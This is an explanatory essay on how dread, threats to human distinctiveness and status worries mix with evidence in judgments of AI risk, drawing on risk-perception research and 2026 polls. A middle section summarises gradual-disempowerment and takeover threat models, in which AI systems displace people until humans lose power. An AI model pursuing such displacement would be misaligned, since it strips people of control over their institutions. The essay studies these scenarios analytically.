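# Telling dread and threats to human identity apart from evidence of danger in judgments of AI risk

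## What goes into a judgment that AI is dangerous

Citizens, workers and specialists all make judgments of AI risk, which are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people's estimates of risk depend not only on the record of deaths, injuries and losses, but also on how a technology makes them feel, whether they chose it and who controls it. Because AI writes, converses and gives advice, it can also unsettle a person's idea of what makes humans special, or of what that person in particular is good for, which pesticides and power stations mostly do not. Such a reaction doesn't show whether AI is safe or dangerous, so anyone assessing the danger needs to know how much of a given judgment, alarmed or calm, rests on evidence.

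Suppose a translator at a hospital tells a friend that AI is dangerous, and the friend asks why. She says that last month the hospital's new translation program dropped the word "not" from an instruction about taking a second dose of a blood thinner, and a nurse caught the error just in time. She says every hospital will soon run the same program, so one bad update could hurt thousands of people before anyone could stop it. The program also writes good condolence letters, which she finds creepy. And the doctors, who used to ask for her by name, now only want her to check its work.

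The dropped word is plainly evidence of harm. The bad update is harder to classify. It involves a claim that engineers could check, that shared software fails everywhere at once, but the idea also horrifies her before anyone has checked it. The condolence letters give her no evidence about whether patients will get the wrong dose. The doctors' new manners are a real loss to her, but they don't make a wrong dose more likely either. She calls all four "dangerous".

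A colleague with the same hurt pride concludes instead that there is nothing to worry about, because no machine could ever really translate and so the hospital will drop the program within a year. That is also a judgment of risk, and it is based on even less evidence than hers.

### The terms

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm. A translation program that can drop a "not" from a dosing instruction is a hazard, however the hospital staff feel about it. *Risk* is the probability and size of a stated harm, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance in a given year that the program's errors kill a patient. The same hazard can carry a large or small risk depending on the circumstances. If a pharmacist checks every sheet, the program can still drop a word, but fewer patients take the wrong dose. A *risk rating* is a person's answer on a scale from "low risk" to "high risk". It is not a probability,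 because two people who both tick "high" may have very different odds in mind.

A *hazard signal* is an observation that is more likely if a stated harm is coming than if it is not. The dropped "not" is a hazard signal for injury, because a program that is going to injure somebody makes such slips more often than one that is not. The graceful condolence letter is not a signal for injury, but it might be one for fraud, since a program that writes well enough to move the bereaved may also write well enough to defraud them. Whether an observation is a signal therefore depends on the harm in question, and the translator has not yet said which harm she means.

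*Affect* is a quick feeling that something is good or bad. Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a review from 2005, call it a "faint whisper of emotion" and invite the reader to notice how fast a feeling arrives with the word "treasure" or the word "hate". If someone winces at the letters "AI" in a headline before reading the rest, the wince is affect. (When people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from that overall feeling, psychologists speak of the affect heuristic.)

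*Dread* has a narrower meaning in risk research than in ordinary speech. It refers to a cluster of ratings of how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary people think a hazard is. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and killed people who had never agreed to its existence would rate high on all four.

*Identity threat*, which psychologists also call symbolic threat, is a perceived threat to a group's values or its sense of who it is. The translator's unease about the condolence letters is a form of it that researchers call distinctiveness threat, where machines seem to erase the line between humans and other things. *Status threat* is a perceived loss of rank or esteem, for humans as a whole or for a profession, as when the doctors no longer ask for her by name. A *realistic threat* is a perceived threat to safety, jobs, resources or power, and she perceives one if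 she fears that the hospital will cut her job. Unemployment is a harm with a probability and a size, so an assessor should not dismiss that fear as wounded pride. Rank and income tend to go together, and she may not know which loss bothers her more.

### Dread, the unknown and outrage

The technical sense of dread comes from the psychometric paradigm, a line of psychological research in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the qualities that go with a high rating of risk. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power, on nine qualities. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. By the time Slovic summed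 up the field in *Perception of Risk* (1987), the lists had grown to 81 hazards and 18 qualities.

Eighteen ratings for each of 81 hazards are too many to take in, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few composite scores, called factors, that reproduce most of the pattern. If the hazards that people call uncontrollable are mostly the ones they also call catastrophic and fatal, factor analysis combines those three qualities into a single factor.

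Slovic's 1987 account centres on two factors. "Dread" risk combines the qualities already listed with a sense that some people get the benefits while others bear the danger. "Unknown" risk covers hazards that people see as new, unobservable, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles scored low on both. Handguns scored high on dread but low on the unknown factor, and microwave ovens did the opposite. AI would probably score high on both, because it is new, most people cannot observe how it works, its worst effects are supposed to lie ahead, and in the more pessimistic accounts nobody controls it.

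Slovic and colleagues conclude that in these early studies feelings of dread were "the major determiner" of how the public perceived and accepted risk across a wide range of hazards. "Determiner" is a strong word for correlations between ratings. Dread may have raised people's ratings of risk, or their beliefs about the risk may have produced the dread, and the correlations fit both explanations equally well. Only an experiment can show which way the influence runs.

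Dread can also include factual claims. People who call a hazard "catastrophic", "fatal" or "uncontrollable" are describing it as well as reacting to it, and for some hazards the description is true. An assessor who discounted all of the translator's dread would also discard her claim that nobody could stop a bad update in time, which should be checked. Calling a risk "unknown" is likewise both a reaction and a claim. Ignorance about a technology is a fair reason to widen the range of estimates, but it is not by itself a reason to raise the estimate.

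The results also don't explain why the translator fears AI and her colleague doesn't. The researchers averaged the ratings over respondents before they looked for factors, so the results describe how a group perceives differences between hazards.

Peter Sandman, an adviser on risk communication, took the next step. As Slovic and colleagues recount, he noted that dread goes along with voluntariness, controllability, lethality and fairness, and he built those qualities into an "outrage model". Its best-known form is a formula:

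Risk = Hazard + Outrage

"Risk" here means how strongly the public reacts, not the probability and size of a harm. Suppose two offices use the same AI program to screen for fraud, with the same rate of false accusations and the same consequences for the people accused. One is a bank whose customers signed up for the screening. The other is a welfare office that imposed it without telling anyone. Outrage will be much greater at the welfare office, and Sandman's formula correctly predicts more protest there, but a claimant is no likelier than a bank customer to be falsely accused. The formula also has no units, because indignation can't be added to deaths per year. Sandman thought outrage was the main reason the public and the experts evaluated risks differently, and his formula is useful as a description of reactions.

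Outrage can still be worth considering. The welfare claimants may be right that the office treated them unfairly, and unfairness can matter to a decision about the program even if it doesn't change the error rate.

### What the polls of 2026 measure

American polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on a poll published on October 8 by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% thought AI was developing "too fast".

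On October 20, Chapman University in California released its yearly Survey of American Fears, and AI was in the top ten for the first time. The university surveyed 1,221 adults online in April, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026). AI harming the political process ranked third, at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%.

These figures come from quite different questions. Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that "could potentially" happen. Chapman counts the people who call themselves afraid or very afraid. AP-NORC asked about speed, and a person may find the pace too fast because of concerns about safety, schools or job security. Pew Research Center (2026) asked most openly about feeling. In June it asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life "makes you feel" more excited or more concerned; 52% chose concerned, 9%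 excited and 37% both equally.

A *Politico* poll in September included the nearest thing to a question about probability. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, reports that roughly two thirds of Americans in that poll saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. An assessor would still want a number, since "moderate" might mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to the next.

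Rankings of fears can rest on differences too small to be meaningful. Tangermann's headline claim that Americans fear AI more than a loved one's cancer rests on the gap between 51.9% for AI's effect on politics and 51.8% for a loved one's serious illness. In a sample of 1,221, that gap is about one person, and the ordinary sampling error for each share is almost three percentage points either way. The other AI item in the top ten, on the economy, ranked below both the illness and the death of loved ones. Tangermann does caution against taking the exact ranking too seriously, and quotes the Chapman sociologist Ashley Wendell Kranjac, who points out that many fears fell in 2026.

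AI's arrival in the top ten is also partly due to a change in the questionnaire. Ayhan reports in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of an English news report, that the Chapman researchers first added separate questions about AI fears in 2026, so we can't know how those items would have ranked a year earlier. The previous year's list, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), does include an item on AI replacing people in the workforce. Its 49.2% would have been enough for eighth place in 2026.

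A fear's rank can mislead. Biological warfare entered the top ten in 2026, and Ayhan quotes the survey's founder, Christopher Bader, on the rise in this fear. But the share of people who feared it fell from 52.3% in 2025 to 48.2% in 2026. It moved up the ranking because other fears fell further.

None of this means that the worry is slight. About half of American adults say that they are afraid of what AI may do to politics or the economy, and that is a large share on any reading. What the figures leave out is the reason. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a respondent's concern is a weighted sum:

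concern = a × (estimated risk) + b × (dread) + c × (identity threat) + d × (status threat) + everything else

A poll of concern measures only the left-hand side and nothing on the right. Quinnipiac's 73% could come from a population in which everyone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 30% and feels fairly calm about it, or from one in which everyone puts it at one in a thousand and finds the thought unbearable. A larger sample would only measure the left-hand side more precisely.

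Feelings may also be a poor gauge of the odds because they may barely change when the odds do. Citing work by George Loewenstein and colleagues, Slovic and colleagues say that people's images of winning a lottery, and their feelings about it, are likely to be much the same whether the chance is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000. If thoughts of extinction work the same way, two people who are "very concerned" can differ a thousandfold in their estimates of its probability.

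The 73% doesn't prove that the public is overreacting either, because Quinnipiac asked about the largest possible harm. With some eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that harm amounts to eight million expected deaths. A person who believed in that chance could sensibly answer "very concerned" without feeling any dread.

Pollsters sometimes ask follow-up questions that hint at why people are worried. When Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. If discomfort at humanlike machines were the main source of worry, one might expect more concern about the agents. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a respondent who fears human misuse most may still find the machines unsettling. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.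 Distrust can contribute to outrage in Sandman's sense, but it can also be a conclusion people have drawn from how companies behave. Quinnipiac University Poll introduces its survival figure as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and such warnings can both give readers evidence and frighten them.

In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who use AI at least weekly feared harm to politics, against 55% of those who never use it, カラパイア reports. Users may have learned what the systems can and cannot do, in which case their lower figure reflects better evidence. Familiarity may instead have reduced their dread without any change in the danger. Or people who were never much afraid may be the ones who took up AI. The Chapman team could not tell whether use had lowered the fear. David Brancaccio, who covered the survey in Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds*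 (2026), wondered whether familiarity breeds trust or "techies" are optimists by nature, and could not tell from the data either. Answering the question would require measuring each ingredient of the judgment separately and running experiments that change one while holding the others constant.

### The order of work

An assessor first turns "AI is dangerous" into a claim about a particular harm, to particular people, by a particular date, because until then nobody can say which observations are hazard signals. The assessor next measures how far affect and dread move a person's risk rating, and then uses separate questionnaires to measure how much that person feels a threat to human distinctiveness or to rank. These measures show only correlations, so the assessor turns to experiments that hold the danger fixed while changing the unsettling features, or the reverse.

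The assessor then puts experts and industry insiders through the same tests as everyone else before relying on their estimates. They have more evidence than the translator, but their verdict on AI can also help or ruin their careers and reputations. It makes sense to put a number on the risk only after these tests, using methods that leave less room for feeling. The number won't account for all of the dread, so the last task is to decide how much the remaining dread should count when people choose what to do about AI.

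## Stating the worry so that evidence can count for or against it

The hospital translator's claim that "AI is dangerous" can't turn out to be wrong, because she hasn't said what she expects to happen. The assessor's first job is to get her to name the events she expects.

Risk analysts in other fields already have a routine for this. The US National Academies' report *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses "risk" to refer to four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. For worries about AI, it helps to add two more: who would suffer the harm, and what observation would raise or lower the estimate. Here is the translator's worry about the blood thinner in this form.

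| Entry | The translator's worry |
|---|---|
| Who | Patients at this hospital who read their dosing instructions in translation |
| What harm, and how bad | Bleeding after a double dose, from a longer stay in hospital to death |
| Mechanism | The program drops a "not", nobody who reads both languages checks the sheet, and the patient follows it |
| By when | The end of 2027 |
| Would raise the estimate | An audit of 5,000 old sheets finds more dropped negatives |
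| Would lower it | The audit finds none |
| Separately, what matters | A grieving family deserves a letter from a person |

The probability can stay blank for now. Engineers can check the mechanism by finding out whether any pharmacist involved reads both languages, since one would be enough to interrupt it. The date makes it possible to judge the claim false if the predicted event hasn't happened by then.

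The two entries about the audit depend on each other. Suppose the assessor puts the chance of an injury by the end of 2027 at 10%, and the chance that the audit finds more dropped negatives at 20%. If such a finding would raise the estimate to 30%, a clean audit has to lower it to 5%, because today's estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

10% = (20% × 30%) + (80% × 5%)

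If a bad audit would make the translator more worried but a clean one would not make her less worried, her probabilities are inconsistent. A hospital manager who would be reassured by a clean audit but no more worried by a bad one makes the same mistake.

The last entry, that a grieving family deserves a letter from a person, is a value judgment, so no audit could refute it. The National Academies' committee says that a well-done risk analysis separates the description of the risk from the value judgments of the people who have to decide. The easiest way to do that is to write the two down separately.

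Her colleague's reassurance should be testable too. "No machine could ever really translate" is as hard to test as "AI is dangerous". His prediction that the hospital will drop the program within a year is easier to test. If he adds that the hospital will drop it because it makes more serious errors than the human translators, someone can check the comparison by counting serious errors.

### Six statements, sorted

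Most worries about AI mix a forecast with a judgment about what is worth having. The table separates the two for six common ones.

| Statement | Hazard claim | Value claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will help criminals break into hospitals" | Patients miss treatment when attackers lock the records | Nothing in dispute | Hazard |
| "AI will write better novels than people" | None as it stands | It matters that people write the best novels | Value, if it is a worry at all |
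| "People will have no say in how they are governed" | Governments neglect people they no longer need | People ought to govern themselves, even if machines would do it well | Both |
| "AI will leave people with no reason to strive" | Fewer people learn difficult skills, and more become depressed | A life without hard-won achievement is a worse life | Both |
| "It is degrading to treat a chatbot as a person" | None | Self-respect rules it out | Value |
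| "Humans will become obsolete" | Depends on the meaning of "obsolete" | Depends on the same thing | Unclear |

Every hazard claim contains a value judgment, because calling an injury a harm means saying it is bad. In the hospital, that judgment can go unstated because nobody disputes it.

A thought experiment in the British magazine Prospect helps with the harder cases. The transition to a highly automated world is imagined to be magically smooth, with no harm or disruption, and the question is whether we should want to live there. Any objection that remains is a value claim. There would be no remaining objection to the hospital break-ins if no patient suffered. But if machines passed exactly the laws that citizens would have voted for, many citizens would still object. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas defends an ethics for AI that would give their objection some weight, because it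 values procedures and participation as well as outcomes.

The statement about novels is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and it includes no harm to anyone. It becomes a hazard claim if the speaker adds that novelists will lose their income, and there is some evidence for a worry of that kind. In *Creative destruction* (2026), an experiment in which people and AI made games for paying customers, the AI's games outperformed those of amateurs and professionals even when customers knew that no human had made them. This is evidence about game sales, and a novelist could fairly reply that readers are different. It is not evidence that it matters who writes the best novels.

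"Humans will become obsolete" needs rewording before anyone can classify it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps people's arguments about AI risk as causal chains, found seven chains of this type from six speakers. In the typical chain, AI reaches human ability, people stop contributing "a unique, necessary role", AI learns to operate without them, and it takes the dominant position on Earth. But a role can be necessary without being unique. A hospital with two good translators still needs one of them, even though neither is unique. The claim is about value if the speaker regrets that people are no longer unique, and about a hazard if the speaker expects people to fare badly once nobody needs them.

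### Whether lost distinctiveness is a harm

Some philosophers and scientists think the distress at no longer being unique will pass, as earlier distress did when people got used to living on a planet that isn't the centre of the universe. Fleischhacker, Ivkic and Roithmayr (2025) suggest in *Who Are You, AI?* that AI may be a fourth humiliation of humanity, after those brought by Copernicus, Darwin and Freud.

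The Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became number one "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, finds little of this complaint justified. Being the best adds only a little to the value of playing superb games, and a fighter jet's speed doesn't diminish what the fastest human sprinter has achieved. Karlan starts from the view that achievements are good because they develop capacities characteristic of human beings, but those capacities don't have to be ours alone. If aliens who could reason as we do turned up tomorrow, reasoning well would still be worth the effort. Chess is also evidence against despair, since engines have beaten the best players for over twenty years and the game is more popular than ever.

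In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman reaches a similar view from personal experience. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has had fits of dread about automation roughly once a week since ChatGPT came out, and asks whether they are a sign that something of real value will be lost. Lederman thinks Alexander Fleming's life would not have been worse if an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, because what mattered was the suffering that Fleming relieved. A world that didn't need human work could therefore be better overall. Lederman compares the dread to grief for the dying dialects of an Alpine valley, which people can mourn without wanting the valley's old poverty back.

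I trust the chess example less than its admirers do, because people watch chess to see people play, but they buy most other things for the product. In *Creative destruction*, labelling a game as human-made did not raise what customers would pay, and neither did telling them that the money would go to its human maker. Even a temporary harm is still a harm. Lederman expects the next generation to manage well but also expects the dread to stay.

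Other writers hold that the loss is real and lasting. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation opens an "achievement gap" at work because people who used to do something difficult now tend the machine that does it. Karlan accepts a version of this, despite being unmoved by the complaint about being number one. Biologists once needed great skill to work out how a protein folds, and the program AlphaFold now predicts it. Learning the skill might still be worthwhile, but universities paid for it because it was useful, and they may stop. Karlan adds that the remaining chances to achieve something would go mostly to people who are already well off.

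Economists can model this kind of loss. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, counts the lost meaning of work as a loss of welfare and shows that an invention can be profitable even when it lowers welfare overall. *Creative destruction* points out that GDP would miss the loss, because it records what people buy and earn but leaves out the satisfaction they take in making things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the fear of Gregory Conti, a colleague of the author, that people will lose their reasons to strive along with their jobs. It replies that AI may also inspire the ambitious, and that economic necessity never guaranteed anyone a meaningful life.

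A machine that matches human abilities threatens human dignity less than it may seem to. *Dignity as Answerability* argues that AI now matches or exceeds people in the behaviour that was supposed to set them apart, such as showing intelligence and self-control, so human dignity can't depend on people alone having those traits. They were always an odd basis for dignity, since few people believe that a small child has less of it than a chess champion.

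The strongest arguments for a lasting loss have little to do with being unique. Danaher, Nyholm and Karlan describe changes in what people spend their days doing and in what anyone will pay them for, and an assessor can observe both. The claim "By 2030, most hospital translators will only check machine output, and fewer of them will find their work worthwhile" includes victims, a mechanism and a date, and a survey could refute it. Whether the loss would outweigh cheaper and faster translation is a value question. By contrast, if a machine became as good as a translator and nothing else in her life changed, it is hard to say what harm she would have suffered beyond the discomfort.

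### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to treat talk of lost human distinctiveness as an early sign that people are losing power. Its scenario requires no machine rebellion and no sudden jump in what AI can do.

It begins with the question of why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so an economy that ignored people would lose its workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

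Then AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. As wages shrink, people lose power as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because a government that supports its citizens and no longer lives on their taxes has less reason to listen to them. They point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on their citizens.

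The milder possible outcome is *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous or grow richer but decide less and less. The harsher one is *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to get land, energy or food because machines have outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and people then can't afford what they need to survive.

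On this argument, machines' ability to do people's work matters because being needed gives people bargaining power. When only the translator could do her job, she could threaten to leave, and the hospital had to listen. She has lost that power whether or not she feels diminished. Whether the feeling is itself evidence of the loss is a separate question. The abilities that matter here are the ones that give people bargaining power, and being good at Go has given it to very few people.

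Rentier states are the closest thing to a historical test of the argument, and they support it only in part. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Income that doesn't depend on citizens lets a government neglect them but doesn't force it to.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that real societies fight back. What people believe about a technology also changes what happens, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank, so people who fear losing their power may organise early enough to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, and reply that companies that profit from automation will use their money to shape policy and public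 opinion. Nobody has measured which of these forces is stronger. I think Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth, unopposed decline, but a weaker reason for comfort, because Jedlička expects major social conflict instead.

The claim also contains a value judgment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to regain it, and notes that somebody has to judge which kinds of influence matter. An assessor might settle on this: "By 2040, the elected government of some large democracy, backed by a majority of voters, will try to take back decisions about policing or welfare from AI systems and will fail." People could disagree about whether that is the kind of influence that matters and still be able to tell whether it had happened.

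Observations that would count before 2040 are harder to find. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the amount that AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of laws. The first three would probably rise in a good future too, so on their own they are weak evidence of danger. A booming economy wouldn't count against the claim either, because relative disempowerment would come with one. Smaller failed reversals would be better evidence, such as a city that votes to bring back human caseworkers and finds that nobody is left who knows how the system works.

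*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches real conversations with AI models for signs of disempowerment, meaning cases in which users come away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't authentically their own. It doesn't count deference alone as disempowerment, which is sensible, since most of us defer to experts such as dentists. It also treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more structural than anything in a single conversation, so even a rise in the cases it looks for would be only weak evidence of that larger harm.

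*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink so subtly that nobody notices until it is gone. That may be true, but if we would see nothing whether or not people were losing control, then seeing nothing should neither raise nor lower our estimate of how likely it is that they are.

### Claims with no victim or no observation

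A strict assessor might count something as a hazard only if it has a named victim, which can be a group such as next year's patients, and an effect that can be observed. This rule correctly excludes the prospect of AI writing better novels than people do, but it also excludes some things that thoughtful people consider harms.

van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that using a chatbot can violate a person's self-respect. Chatbots imitate human conversation but lack the moral and rational capacities that mutual respect requires, and people end up treating them much as they would treat another moral agent. Suppose a widower chats with one every evening and enjoys it. If the argument is right he is wronging himself, so there is a victim, but no observation of him would tell us whether the argument is right. His mood and his sleep might both have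 improved.

Official definitions are broader than the rule. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, counts psychological harm, violations of human rights and harm to communities, and allows that some harms are intangible or unquantifiable. That is a good reason to keep claims of such harms, but it doesn't follow that they belong in the same column as a double dose of blood thinner.

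It is better to record the widower's case as a value claim and leave the probability blank for good. A 30% chance that chatbots violate his dignity, the kind of probability some philosophers assign to moral claims, would measure doubt about an argument. Adding it to a 2% chance of an overdose would produce a meaningless number. A value claim can still decide the matter without a probability. A hospital may refuse to let AI write condolence letters simply because its staff think it wrong, without inventing a risk to patients.

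Value claims can also gain observables. If a legislature gives patients the right to hear a diagnosis from a human being, a diagnosis delivered by a machine violates that right, with an identifiable victim and date, and falls under Perset and Aranda's definition. The rule is too harsh on claims about physical or economic harm that merely lack an observable so far. "People will slowly lose control of their government" was vague before anyone proposed ways to measure it, but it would have been wrong to call it false.

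### Material harms in the language of human specialness

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a worry because it sounds like wounded pride. *Offloading Ourselves*, in The New Atlantis, raises the worry that humanlike AI calls into question "our privileged status as language- and tool-using animals". A reader who dismissed this as vanity might overlook the same passage's point that newer AI agents can control computers and robots. A badly instructed robot can break someone's arm, regardless of what anyone thinks about human status.

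People mix the two in the same way in ordinary speech. One person interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI, wondered whether many people would "only end up working for AI" once its emotional abilities surpassed those of most humans. The part about emotional abilities sounds like a threat to human distinctiveness, while the part about working for AI is a forecast about jobs and power, close to the one Kulveit and colleagues defend at length.

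So when the translator says that the program "cheapens" what she knows, the assessor should ask whether she means that it hurts her pride or lowers her pay. She may well mean both. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as eliminate some jobs. Her hourly rate over the next two years would show whether the value of her own expertise has changed.

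Belief in human specialness can keep people from seeing a material harm they are about to suffer. The human game makers in *Creative destruction* expected their games to outsell the AI's, and they changed their minds only after seeing the AI at work. The translator's colleague has a similar expectation about translation.

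## Measuring how far feeling drives a risk rating

Feeling can still affect a risk rating after the worry has been written down as a testable claim. The hospital translator might rate the risk in her blood thinner entry at 9 out of 10 and a pharmacist at 4, even if they agreed on every word of the entry. The gap may come partly from what each knows about the program and partly from how much each dislikes it. Psychologists have a theory about how dislike affects risk ratings, which they tested on nuclear power and food preservatives long before anyone applied it to AI.

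### One feeling, two ratings

When people rate activities for risk and benefit, they tend to give the risky ones low marks for benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, mention smoking and food additives as things that people see as risky and not very useful, and vaccines and X-rays as the reverse. This pattern is odd because riskier activities are probably more beneficial in reality. Societies tend to ban dangerous things that do no good, so the dangerous things that remain, such as cars, should mostly be useful.

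Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured the relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two ways, and both times found that people tended to see riskier activities as less beneficial. They also found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it tended to do the opposite.

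The affect heuristic is one explanation of this finding. Suppose someone asks you how risky nuclear power is. A proper answer would require accident records, the half-life of plutonium and some idea of how much lung disease other energy sources cause. But an image comes to mind first, perhaps of Chernobyl, with a bad feeling attached. Within seconds, you give a rating that fits the feeling. When you are then asked about the benefits of nuclear power, the same feeling leads you to rate them low. You have rated the risks high and the benefits low without comparing them. The translator may do the same when she remembers the program's condolence letters, shudders, and gives the program a 9 for risk and a 2 for benefit.

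The same pattern could arise without any feeling. A person who hears "how risky is it?" may take the question to mean "how bad is it on balance?" and report the risks minus the benefits. Finucane and colleagues call this a judgment of "net riskiness" and concede that the 1994 results can't exclude it. They ran two experiments to test whether the affect heuristic was a better explanation.

### Hurried ratings and one-sided texts

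Careful subtraction takes time, so the first experiment limited how long some participants had to answer. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, including cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. About half had 5.2 seconds per item before the computer beeped. The others had no time limit.

Finucane and colleagues then calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings. A correlation ranges from −1 to +1. It is negative if high ratings on one scale go with low ratings on the other, and zero if the two are unrelated. They first calculated it across students for each item, and the average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and +0.07 without it. When they calculated it across items for each student, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and fell just short of the usual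 threshold for statistical significance.

Haste on its own should add random errors, which pull a correlation towards zero. The correlation became stronger instead, which is some evidence for the heuristic. But the sample was small and the time pressure was mild. The hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others about 5.5, so neither group was doing much analysis.

The second experiment is more useful to an assessor because it changed what people knew. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for risk and benefit on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated everything again. One group's texts described only high risks, another's only low risks, a third's only high benefits and a fourth's only low benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described its safety record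 and the federal inspectors at every plant, but did not mention how much electricity the plants could supply.

In the group that read about inspectors, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. A reader who judges risks and benefits separately would have no obvious reason to change the benefit rating after reading about inspectors.

Individual students followed the predicted pattern far less consistently than the group averages did. Across all the texts, students' ratings of the quality the text left out moved in the predicted direction 34% of the time, in the opposite direction 22% of the time, and not at all 44% of the time. So one-sided information can shift a group's average even though most of its members don't respond as predicted.

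Two decades later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), with the original texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating for the quality that readers had *not* read about.

| What readers learned | Other rating | Predicted change | Actual change (10-point scale) |
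|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, and the effects were not tiny. The prediction about low benefits failed. Readers of those texts rated the technology's benefits considerably lower, but they didn't rate its risks higher. In the original experiment, the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives hadn't worked as predicted either. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of small benefits may not provoke much feeling, and that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. The second explanation would count in favour of people's judgment.

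The replication is strong evidence that one-sided information affects both ratings, but it doesn't show that feeling is the reason. Neither team showed that the texts first changed how people felt about a technology and that this feeling then changed the other rating. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that a more cognitive explanation is still possible. For example, many people may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad", and "beneficial" little more than "good".

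People probably don't produce the inverse relation just by trying to make their two answers consistent. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) asked 602 young Swedish adults to rate 64 activities, from playing chess to taking ecstasy. One group rated only the risks and another only the benefits, so nobody in either group had two answers to reconcile. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 in a third group that rated both. Skagerlund and colleagues warn against inferring too much about individuals from group averages like these. When they calculated a separate correlation for each person in the third group, the average was −0.50, and the correlations varied a good deal.

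### What the German data on AI can show

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) looked for the inverse relation in judgments of AI. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, such as AI "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". They used six-point scales that included personal risk and benefit.

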